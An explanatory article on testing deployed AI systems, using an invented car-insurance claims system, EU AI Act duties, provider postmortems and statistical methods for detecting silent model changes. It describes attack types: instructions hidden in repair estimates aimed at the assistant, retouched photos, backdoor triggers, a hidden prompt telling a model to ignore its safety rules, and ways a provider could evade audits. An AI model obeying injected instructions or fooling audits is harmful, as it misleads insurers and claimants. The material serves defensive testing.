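# Testing deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and resistance to attack

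## What is tested and what the terms mean

Testing a deployed AI system means measuring how a working product behaves under the conditions in which people use it. This includes ordinary quality control, such as counting correct answers, and testing how well the product resists people who try to make it fail or take something from it. Both differ from benchmarking an AI model, because the model is only one component of the product.

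An AI model is a computation that turns an input into a prediction, a classification or a piece of text. An AI system is the whole working product. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on AI cybersecurity from two European standards bodies, likewise treats the model as one part of the system, together with data processing, the mechanisms that run the model, and the interfaces. Products based on language models usually have more parts, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every request), filters on inputs and outputs, a search over stored documents, and tools that let the model take actions such as starting a payment. The deployed configuration is the exact model version, prompts, thresholds, settings and connections in use at a given time, and a change to any of them can change the results.

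### An invented example

Suppose that a car insurer runs an automated claims system. The insurer is invented, and so is every figure about it.

Claimants upload photos of the damage. An image classifier sorts each photo into minor damage, serious damage or total loss, and attaches a confidence score; photos that score below a set threshold go to a human assessor. A language-model assistant then reads the claim form, the repair estimate and any letters, searches an archive for similar past cases, and proposes a payment. Claimants can also ask the assistant questions in a chat window. Proposals up to €2,000 go out automatically, and a claims handler approves anything larger. The system handles 10,000 claims a month. The insurer trained the classifier itself, starting from a public image network, and rents the language model from an outside company. Under EU law, the insurer is both a provider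 (one who develops a system or markets it under its own name) and a deployer (one who uses a system under its own authority).

Suppose the classifier labelled 94% of photos correctly when its developers tested it alone. In use, a fifth of the photos arrive through a messaging app that compresses them heavily, and the classifier labels only 80% of those correctly. Its accuracy in use is therefore 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 80% = 91.2%. Suppose also that the assistant, tested alone, reads 95% of claim files correctly. A sound proposal needs both the right damage class and a correct reading of the file. If the two kinds of error occur independently, both are right in 0.912 × 0.95, or about 87%, of claims. The system therefore gets roughly 1,300 claims a month wrong, even though its two models scored 94% and 95% when tested separately.

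The true figure could be better than that, because the confidence threshold sends doubtful photos to people, who will catch some of the mistakes. It could also be worse, if the archive search returns misleading cases. The two model scores aren't enough to work it out, so the system needs its own test.

The same applies to attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. If a forged letter persuades the assistant to propose a €9,000 payment, a claims handler still has to approve it, but a €1,900 proposal gets no human review. The language model is equally vulnerable in both cases, and the difference in harm comes entirely from a payment limit that no test of the model would include.

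### The kinds of test

The tests fall into two groups by the cause of failure. Accuracy, drift and robustness tests cover failures caused by chance or change. Tests for evasion, prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction cover deliberate attacks.

| Test | What the tester measures | Where it applies in the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often outputs match the ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which the tester scores them | Damage classes against assessors' findings; proposed payments against those of experienced handlers |
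| Drift | Whether the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them have changed over time in a way that may lower accuracy | New car models in the photos; rising repair prices that make old cases a poor guide |
| Robustness | Whether behaviour stays within stated limits when inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways | Dark or blurred photos; forms with missing pages; an archive search that times out |
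| Evasion | How often an attacker can alter an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output | A retouched photo that turns minor damage into a total loss |
| Prompt injection | How often instructions placed in an input turn a language-model system from its intended use | Direct: instructions typed into the chat window. Indirect: instructions inside a repair estimate that the assistant reads |
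| Poisoning | Whether manipulated training data, retrieved data or pre-trained components could change, or have changed, the system's behaviour | False labels on training photos; fabricated cases in the archive; a tampered version of the public image network |
| Model extraction | How closely, and at what cost, an outsider could copy a model's behaviour or recover its parameters from its answers | Repeated uploads that map where the classifier draws the line between damage classes |

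An adversarial example is an input altered for evasion. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a system learns or retrieves from, while model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component before a developer builds it in. Either kind of poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain sticker on a car's bumper.

Some cases are hard to classify. A photo may be dark because the accident happened at night or because the claimant wanted the scratches to look deeper, and it may not be possible to tell which from the file alone. A document planted in the archive counts as data poisoning if it contains false facts and as indirect prompt injection if it contains instructions to the assistant, and one document can contain both. The meaning of "robustness" also varies between sources. Vassilev and colleagues use it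 for the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy, whereas EU law uses it only for errors and faults and puts attacks under cybersecurity. The narrower, legal sense is more useful for testing because errors and faults need different test methods from attacks.

Testing for attacks differs from measuring average accuracy because an attacker can deliberately repeat a rare error. Suppose the classifier mistakes minor damage for a total loss on one kind of photo, which turns up once in 10,000 claims. The insurer meets that error by chance about once a month, and a random sample of a few hundred claims will probably miss it without much consequence. But a fraudster who discovers the pattern can produce such a photo for every claim. The average error rate describes the chance errors well but is nearly worthless for judging the risk of fraud. To assess that risk, a tester has to search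 for inputs that fail, and the results depend on how hard the tester looks and by what means.

### Threat models and levels of access

Every attack test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The claim "the classifier resists evasion" has no definite meaning without these details.

NIST's taxonomy provides a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. They separate predictive AI, such as the insurer's classifier, from generative AI, such as its assistant. Both parts of the taxonomy apply to a product that contains both types.

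The report classifies attackers' goals by the property the attack breaks. An attack on availability makes the system slow or useless, an attack on integrity makes its outputs wrong, and an attack on privacy reveals information that should stay private. Generative systems add misuse, where the attacker gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent. The report's index lists evasion under integrity and model extraction under privacy, but it lists prompt injection under all four goals. An insurer that tests only whether a forged estimate can raise a payment has covered one goal, and does not know whether the same trick could reveal another customer's file.

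Two threat models for the claims system might read as follows:

- A claimant with a scratched door wants a larger payment. The claimant sees only what the app shows, can alter the photos and documents of their own claim, and can file perhaps three claims a year before the staff grow suspicious.
- A worker at the company that labels the training photos wants a friend's repair shop to profit. The worker can change some thousands of labels and knows the labelling rules, but never touches the live system.

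The claimant's case calls for evasion and prompt-injection tests that allow very few attempts, while the worker's case calls for a check on the training data. The insurer can infer almost nothing about one from a good result on the other.

Testers often choose between two levels of knowledge and access. A tester with white-box access sees the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate which small changes to a photo would change the result most. A tester with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, and has to learn how the model behaves one query at a time. Intermediate levels are also possible. For example, an attacker might know which public network the insurer started from but not have the finished classifier.

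A black-box test gives the tester the same access as a claimant, so it gives a more realistic picture of today's fraud than a white-box test. But fraudsters have years to find a weakness and the tester has a week, so a black-box test that finds nothing may only mean that the tester ran out of time. White-box access makes up for some of this by making the search more efficient, though a claimant may not be able to exploit a weakness found that way. The insurer can run white-box tests only on its classifier, because the company that owns the rented language model does not share the model's parameters.

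Vassilev and colleagues cite real attacks in which altered images led autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and vision systems classified stop signs as speed limit signs. Their taxonomy helps testers describe such attacks, but it is voluntary guidance and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, so someone else must set the pass mark. It also excludes failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy.

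### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers both groups of tests in one article, which applies to high-risk systems. Whether a system is legally high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must make these systems accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree, and keep their performance consistent for as long as they are in use. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use.

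On robustness, the article requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible means. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later operations. The insurer would face this problem if it retrained its models on payments those models had proposed.

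For cybersecurity, Article 15 requires a system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". CEN-CENELEC's draft classes model extraction as a confidentiality attack. Article 15 does not name drift or prompt injection, but its duty of consistent performance gives a provider good reason to test for drift, and its wording on altered use and outputs is broad enough to include prompt injection.

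The article contains no numbers and uses words such as "appropriate", so the provider has to choose a level and defend it. However, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the underlying obligations did not change. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are covered only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August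 2030 regardless of modification.

The hypothetical insurer may not be covered. In its summary of Annex III, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the insurance use as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, which does not include paying car damage claims. The insurer can still use Article 15 as a checklist.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

Companies often meet EU product law by following a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal of the EU, a system built to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, is meant to become the harmonised standard for the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. It does not cover conventional IT security, and its introduction states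 that no measure can remove every risk. The draft is intended to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal, and its contents list has headings for the events that trigger testing and for acceptance criteria. It defines a configuration as the "set of parameters, system prompts, execution settings, and integration settings that influence model behaviour". This definition is helpful because it includes system prompts alongside model parameters, but it is narrower than the deployed configuration described above, which also includes anything that affects the system's behaviour after the model has answered, such as the insurer's €2,000 limit.

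The draft went to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies gather comments and vote, in May 2026. In Lithuania the comment period ran from 15 May to 14 July, according to the national listing of CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). No public report of the result had been found by early December. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for the Act and the rest as still under development. The published standard covers quality management and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). No harmonised standard has been published for Article 15 so far.

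An AI standard with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), with comments left for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could appear with known objections unresolved. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. The quality-management standard was referenced in the Official Journal about a year after its enquiry began. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be referenced there around May 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk date. A delay to the standard would not move that date because, as Legal 500 points out, the legislators set the calendar without tying it to the standards.

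## Recording the deployed configuration and checking that it has not changed

A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it. If the car insurer measures the accuracy of its claims system in March and someone rewrites the assistant's system prompt in April, the March figure does not apply to the changed system. The insurer therefore needs a record of what it tested and a way to tell whether the live system still matches. It can easily check files on its own computers, but checking the rented language model is much harder because the insurer can observe it only through its answers.

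### What the record should hold

| Item | What to record | Invented entry for the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version of every model and its numerical precision, including any smaller model that does part of the work | Classifier 3.2, 16-bit; rented model, release of 4 March, precision unknown |
| Instructions | Full text of the system prompt and of any templates | Assistant prompt, version 41 |
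| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, longest permitted input and answer | Temperature 0, effort high, 2,000-word limit |
| Thresholds | Every cut-off that decides what happens to an output | Photos below 0.85 confidence go to an assessor; payments above €2,000 go to a handler |
| Filters | Rules and version of each input and output filter | Personal-data filter 1.9 |
| Retrieval index | Date and contents of the searchable archive, and how many results the model receives | Archive of 1 March, five cases per search |
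| Tool permissions | What each tool can read, change or send | May read the archive and propose payments; no access to bank details |
| Conversation handling | Which earlier messages the system keeps, shortens or drops | Keeps the last 20 messages |
| Serving software | Versions and start-up options of the programs that run the models | Own server: image and driver versions; rented model: unknown |
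| Hardware | Type and number of processors | Own server: two GPUs; rented model: unknown |
| Third-party services | Who supplies each service, at which address, and who may change it | Model host, messaging app, repair-price feed |

Precision here means the number of bits used to store each of a model's parameters. Using fewer bits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its outputs. It can also activate certain backdoors, which the data-poisoning checks should cover. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word.

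The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives a published example of the technical entries. It describes the reference set-ups against which the company compares model hosts. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it lists eight NVIDIA B200 processors, the version of the serving program, the precision of different parts of the model, and the component that turns the model's text into tool calls. For GLM-5.2, the software image is labelled "latest", which can point to different software later, so the version number beside it matters.

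A hash, a short code computed from a file, is safer than a label because it changes if even one character of the file does. The insurer can store a hash of each prompt, rule file, classifier file and archive snapshot, and have a program compare them with the live system every hour. "Unknown" is also a useful entry because it shows which parts the insurer has to check by their behaviour.

### Faults around an unchanged model

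Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that ran the company's Claude models. The faults degraded the models' answers in August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

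On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probability to words that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. Around the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. The bug caused a shortcut for finding the most probable words to sometimes return completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests a server processed together, and even on whether debugging tools were running.

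The faults of spring 2026 lay further from the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* concerns the company's programming assistant, Claude Code. Neither the servers nor the API, the interface through which outside developers use the models, had a fault. Three changes to the product caused the trouble:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium. The aim was to shorten delays.
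- On 26 March, it released code that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt line that held final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. Together with other prompt changes, this made the assistant worse at coding.

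Anthropic had undone or fixed all three changes by 20 April. Its engineers had made them deliberately, so they did not need a configuration record to know what had changed. A dated record is still valuable in such a case because it gives investigators a list of possible causes. In 2025, Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

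### Why ordinary evaluations missed the faults

Before the 2025 faults, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. It concedes that these evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer records a success. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

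Average accuracy also hides rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes every one of those answers wrong, average accuracy falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. If the insurer tests the system on 200 claim files and it gets 87% right, the margin of error is nearly five points either way, several times larger than that drop.

In 2026, some of the internal tests did not run on the public version of Claude Code. Many Anthropic employees used a version meant for trying out new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. The bug appeared only after a long pause, and it passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Several weeks of internal testing measured no loss from the prompt change. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to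 see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Records of real use contained some evidence that the evaluations lacked. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account matches the symptoms in that audit but does not confirm every claim.

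To address these gaps, Anthropic promised after the 2025 faults to run quality evaluations continuously on its actual production systems. After the 2026 faults, it promised that more staff would use the exact public version and that it would run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt. The insurer could likewise test its assistant through the app that claimants use, including conversations that resume after a long break.

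### One model at several providers

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and many companies then sell access to it, each through its own endpoint, the address to which customers send requests. The service may differ between companies even though the model's name is the same.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam 32 times at each of several providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%, with six providers reaching the top score. The lowest score came from a company that openly sells compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%, which a Microsoft engineer traced to old serving software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. A customer who had requested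 high effort would have wrongly recorded "high" as the deployed configuration. Even settings the customer chooses therefore need to be checked by testing the model's behaviour.

Large differences persisted a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared endpoints with a reference, its own installation of the same models, on tool use, hard science questions and recall from long documents. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on the tool-use test, against 37% for the reference. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored half the reference score or less on the science questions. Such gaps are avoidable, since most endpoints for a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the reference within the margin of error.

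Providers differ in ways that accuracy scores do not show. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts of the same model differed in maximum input length, speed and error messages, and that speed also changed over time. Some failed requests returned a success code and an empty reply. The assistant in the claims system might treat such a failure as a blank letter. Li and colleagues work for a company that routes requests between providers, so they have a commercial interest in these differences, but a customer can easily test for an empty reply.

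Even a single provider may give different answers to the same request. For *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) classified sentences from British party manifestos using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. They ran each sentence 100 times on each of eight models. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time. For five of the models, most of the variation arose within single providers. When the researchers ran the task on their own hardware at temperature zero, the results were perfectly reproducible.

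### The two-sample permutation test

This variation rules out the simplest check, which would be to ask one fixed question each morning and raise an alarm if the answer differs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to hosted copies of two open-weight models and to local copies, always with the most probable word selected. The hosted and local outputs never matched exactly. A useful test therefore has to compare two collections of answers and ask whether they differ by more than chance would explain. A permutation test does this in six steps:

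1. Fix the prompts, the settings, the number of answers and the acceptable rate of false alarms.
2. Collect answers while the system is in its approved state.
3. Later, collect the same number of answers in the same way.
4. Calculate one number that expresses how far apart the two collections are.
5. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the number again. Repeat many times.
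6. Count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value. If it falls below the chosen false-alarm rate, conclude that the system has changed.

Suppose the insurer asks its assistant to summarise the same invented claim four times in March and four times in April. The March summaries have 41, 44, 46 and 48 words, and the April ones have 52, 53, 57 and 60. The averages, 44.75 and 55.5, differ by 10.75 words. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight summaries "March" and the other four "April". Only the real labelling and its reverse make the averages differ by that much, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the insurer would conclude that something had changed.

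The method needs no theory about how the answers vary, but it assumes that the March and April answers would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. If the insurer collects one set at night and the other at the busiest hour, an ordinary effect of server load could cause a false alarm. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An hourly test makes 8,760 comparisons a year, and at a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 438 would signal a change in an unchanged system, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold.

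### Comparing whole answers

Counting words misses most changes in a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself with a kernel distance, which builds on a measure of similarity between two answers. Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, a token being a word or part of a word. The distance between two collections is then

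distance = (average similarity within the first) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between them).

Suppose two March answers agree on average at 30 of 50 positions, two April answers also agree at 30, and a March and an April answer agree at only 24. The distance is then 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12 (before scaling). If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test can show whether 12 is larger than would be expected by chance.

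Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered by quantization or by adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text). With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the share of real changes it detects) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published parameters at both of the precisions the researchers accepted as normal. Some differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results may no longer describe these services, since the companies have had more than two years to change them, but they showed that an ordinary customer could run such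 a check.

### Tests that need only one token

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These log probabilities carry much more information than the chosen token. For example, a drop in a token's probability from 50% to 48% will rarely change any given answer, but it is visible in the log probabilities. The extra information can also help someone copy the model.

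In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" several times in each period, asking for one token in return each time. For each candidate token, they calculate the absolute difference between its average log probability in the old sample and in the new one. They use the mean of these differences as the test statistic in a permutation test. If a token is missing from a reply's list of log probabilities, they give it the lowest value on that list, because its true value cannot be higher.

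The evaluation covered 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some changed by a single training step. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
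| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Kernel distance | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate. It is clearly cheaper, and at fourteen cents a year for hourly checks, almost anyone could use it.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. They raised an alarm only when the distance exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change (two declined to share details and two did not reply), so it is unknown how many of the 37 were real. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach supplied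 them.

### Border inputs

A customer who sees only the model's text output can get similar sensitivity by choosing prompts carefully. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable next token.

A near-tie is so sensitive because a low temperature magnifies small differences between the scores a model gives to tokens. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e^(difference in scores ÷ temperature). Suppose two tokens are tied, each appearing half the time, and a tiny change to the model puts one ahead by 0.02. At temperature 1, that token's share rises only to 50.5%. At temperature 0.01, the ratio becomes e², or about 7.4, and its share rises to 88%. If one token had already been ahead by a full point, it would appear practically every time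 at temperature 0.01 both before and after the change, so the change would go unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that, as temperature approaches zero, the detectable signal grows without limit for almost any small change if tokens are tied, and vanishes if they are not.

The testers find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and small variations in the computation make exact ties between the most likely answers common, although in theory they should be almost impossible. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 prompts. The testers then collect 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs and later take three new answers to each. If a prompt that used to give two answers now gives only one, the model has probably changed.

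In laboratory tests, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. In a separate trial, the researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI publicly announced one of these changes, saying it had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so the insurer would need to search for new ones after each confirmed change.

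### The rank-based uniformity test

Repeating a one-letter prompt every hour costs little, but a provider that wanted to pass the check could recognise the prompt and send it to the proper model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test whose requests look like ordinary use.

The tester sends each of 100 real user prompts to the provider once, and a trusted local copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. The local copy then scores every answer, including the provider's, by how unexpected its words are, using each word's position in the copy's own ranking of likely next words. For each prompt, the tester finds where the provider's score ranks among the 100 local scores. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest across all the prompts.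 The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anything from none to all of their traffic to a substitute model. Averaged over these shares, the test's power was 64% for a Llama model reduced to 4-bit precision, and between 86% and 90% for models with a hidden system prompt that told them to ignore their safety rules. For two models reduced to 8-bit precision, it was only about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The test also requires a local copy of the model, so it works only on open-weight models. The insurer cannot use the test because it rents a closed model.

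### What a test of the endpoint can miss

A dishonest provider can avoid detection by recognising audit questions and answering them with the genuine model, or by substituting another model for only part of its traffic. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the kernel test flagged the substitution no more often than it would flag the genuine model. A provider can also refuse audit requests. In September 2025, one-token requests for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped working through OpenRouter, though they still worked through OpenAI's own interface.

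*Trust from afar*, a study of altered versions of the older model GPT-2, concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out that a provider switched models during an audit. It proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each answer to a particular model. Cai and colleagues suggest special hardware that certifies which software and model are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, and the hardware method requires the customer to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

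Most customers are more likely to encounter an accidental fault than fraud, and endpoint tests can miss both. The Claude Code changes of 2026 did not affect the API, so testing the API would not have detected them. The routing error of August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests at first. At that rate, a tester who sends 24 independent requests has about an 82% chance (0.992^24) that none of them is misrouted.

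A detected change may also do no harm. Gao and colleagues found that kernel distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. Zhu and colleagues found one host whose answers failed the kernel test every time because it dropped the space at the start of each reply. Once they restored the space, the failure rate fell to 21%.

After an alarm, the insurer should therefore test the system's accuracy on claim files with known answers. While waiting for the result, it could lower its €2,000 limit so that people review more of the payments. An endpoint test also does not detect changes in the claims themselves, which drift testing covers.

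### Where to run the tests

The insurer can test in a staging copy, which has the deployed configuration but no real users. Testing closer to the live service can reveal more but can also do more damage.

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging copy | Effects of a planned change; responses to faults and attacks too risky to try on customers | Live routing, real load, and any difference between the copy and the live system | Little, if the copy has no real data, money or outside connections |
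| Mirrored traffic: a second system receives copies of live requests, and nobody acts on its answers | Behaviour on real claims and at real load | How claimants respond to the new answers; the effects of real tool actions | Privacy; shared services that receive twice the load; real accounts, if a tool stays connected by mistake |
| Small live rollout: a few users get the new version | Real conversations and their consequences | Rare faults, and harm that takes months to appear | The claims of those users |
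| Direct test in production | Faults in the exact service that customers use | Problems the test cases do not trigger | Live records, payments, service speed and other companies' systems |

A small rollout can easily miss a rare fault. If the insurer sends 1% of its 10,000 monthly claims to a new version, that version handles 100 claims a month. If a fault affects 0.8% of claims at random, the chance that it affects none of those 100 is 0.992^100, or about 45%. This is why Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which a change runs for some time before it reaches more users, alongside gradual rollouts and wider evaluations.

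The insurer can test the live service directly with harmless questions that have known answers, such as a request to summarise an invented claim under a marked test account. Tests that poison the archive or try to trigger a forged payment should run in the staging copy. If such a test has to run on the live service, perhaps because the fault lies in live routing, the insurer should first disconnect the payment tool and make sure it can remove every test record.

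### Permission, isolation and third parties

The insurer can authorise tests of its own software, but not of systems that belong to others. The claims system depends on a model host, a messaging app and a repair-price feed, and a large number of test requests could slow those services for other customers or breach their terms of use. Before an attack test or a load test, the insurer should get written permission from every owner whose systems the test may reach. The permission should name the systems, the accounts, the dates, the highest rate of requests, and a person at each company who can stop the test. If an owner refuses, the insurer can replace that service with a simulated one and note in the test record that the real connection remains untested.

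Isolation has to hold even if the AI system behaves unexpectedly. A staging copy should block all outside network connections except those on a short approved list. It should use invented claimants, passwords that do not work on the live system, and a payment tool that only records what it would have paid. A prompt instruction not to contact outsiders is not enough, because the model may not follow it. Before the test, someone should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the copy and confirm that the attempt fails.

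In July 2026, security evaluations of AI systems affected outside organisations' systems. A test plan therefore also needs someone to watch outgoing connections during the test, a way to cut them immediately, and a list of whom to notify if anything escapes the test environment. Mirrored traffic needs separate care because real claims contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. The insurer needs a legal basis for using these claims in tests, and should remove whatever the test does not need before sending copies to another company.

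## Testing a declared accuracy figure

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare an accuracy figure. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires that figure to be a level that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and the instructions for use must mention any known circumstances that could change it. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a test before the system goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider may not run the test first and then choose the metric that looks best.

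The law uses the word "accuracy" broadly. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note that the Commission's request for standards uses the word to mean a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from the statistical measure of the same name. A provider can declare whichever metric suits the task, but must justify the choice in its technical documentation. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the acceptable level of error to providers.

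### Turning the figure into a testable claim

Suppose the insurer declares that its photo classifier is "94% accurate". Nobody can test that statement until the insurer has added some details.

| Detail | Invented entry for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of photos whose damage class matches the finding of human assessors |
| Population | All photos that claimants send, through the app or a messaging service, including those that the system passes to an assessor |
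| Threshold | At least 94%; the test contradicts the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 94% |
| Period | Claims filed from April to June, with classifier 3.2 |

Each entry can change the result. The classifier scored 94% in its developers' test but 91.2% in use, because a fifth of real photos arrive heavily compressed. If the insurer left out the doubtful photos that go to assessors, the figure would probably rise, though the classifier would be no better. The figure also depends on whether the test counts photos or claims. If a claim has four photos and the classifier gets each one right 94% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right in 78% of claims.

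An accuracy claim should state the period it covers because accuracy figures go out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, an article about medical prediction, argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and calibration

Suppose assessors check 1,000 photos and find 30 total losses. The table compares their findings with the classifier's labels. It records only whether a photo shows a total loss, so confusing minor with serious damage does not count as an error here.

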